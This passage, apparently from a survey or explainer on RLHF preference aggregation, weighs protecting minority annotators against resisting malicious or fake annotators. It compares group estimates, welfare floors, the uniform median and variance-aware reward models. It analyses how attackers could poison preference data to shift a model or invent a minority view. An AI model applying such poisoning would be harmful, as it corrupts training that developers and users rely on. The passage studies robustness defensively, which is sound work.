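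### Disagreement is not corruption

A method that discounts unusual annotators treats them as if they were wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which disagreement came from ambiguous text, subjective interpretation or different values. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators choose A 60% of the time, and the other 10 choose it 10% of the time because A assumes a religion they do not share. A's average share is 55%. If the analyst discards the most unusual 10% of annotators, that share rises to 60% and the minority loses all influence.

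Some researchers build this assumption into their methods. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which covers training image generators on human preferences, aims at "rectifying the negative influence of minority preferences". *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem when many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Standard defences can exclude honest participants from minority groups because their contributions look like attacks.

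Repeated labels from the same people can show whether a 60–40 split reflects two groups with firm preferences or one population that finds the choice difficult. But they can't distinguish sincere annotators from strategic ones, because ten attackers who always choose B produce the same labels as ten people who always prefer B.

### Protecting minorities without helping attackers

Estimating each group's preferences separately keeps a minority visible but makes its estimate easier to corrupt. If five malicious annotators join the 100 in the example and always choose A, the overall share choosing A rises from 55% to 57%. If they all claim to belong to the minority of ten, that group's share rises from 10% to 40%. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) proves that the unfairness an adversary can cause is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group. Separate estimates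 are therefore safe only if the developer can verify membership and the group has far more honest members than attackers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose guaranteeing each person or group a minimum level of welfare, such as the welfare they would get from a model that chooses at random. In data from 2,387 annotators, ordinary RLHF left some people below this level. But a minimum for every individual gives an attacker a veto. If one annotator reports the exact opposite of the average preference, any model that benefits people on average harms that annotator, so the best permitted model is no better than random choice. A minimum for a verified group is harder to exploit because the attacker has to change the group's average.

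Another option is to cap each annotator's influence without discarding anyone. The uniform median does this for a single quantity. The table compares it with the mean and the ordinary median for 100 annotators on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rule | 60 want 0 and 40 want 10 | 80 want 1 and 20 attackers report 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary median | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform median | 4 | 2 |

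One annotator can move the uniform median by at most 0.1, so a share ε of attackers can move it by at most 10ε. The uniform median gives a large minority some influence and remains strategyproof, but the attackers in the last column move it by one point, while the ordinary median does not move. Fake accounts also weaken this protection, because each one adds to the attackers' share.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by giving groups influence in proportion to their size. This method limits how much a group can gain by lying when every group reports strategically, though it is not strictly strategyproof.

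Developers can also report the spread of opinion instead of a single score. Some reward models estimate a mean and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone cannot identify both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse quality labels to set the scale.

Reporting the spread of preferences excludes no annotators, but the developer still has to decide how the model should respond, and attackers can use fake annotators to invent a minority view. If 20% of annotators appear to prefer B and up to 10% of all annotators may be fake, between 11% and 22% of the genuine annotators prefer B. If only 8% appear to prefer B, all of them may be fake.
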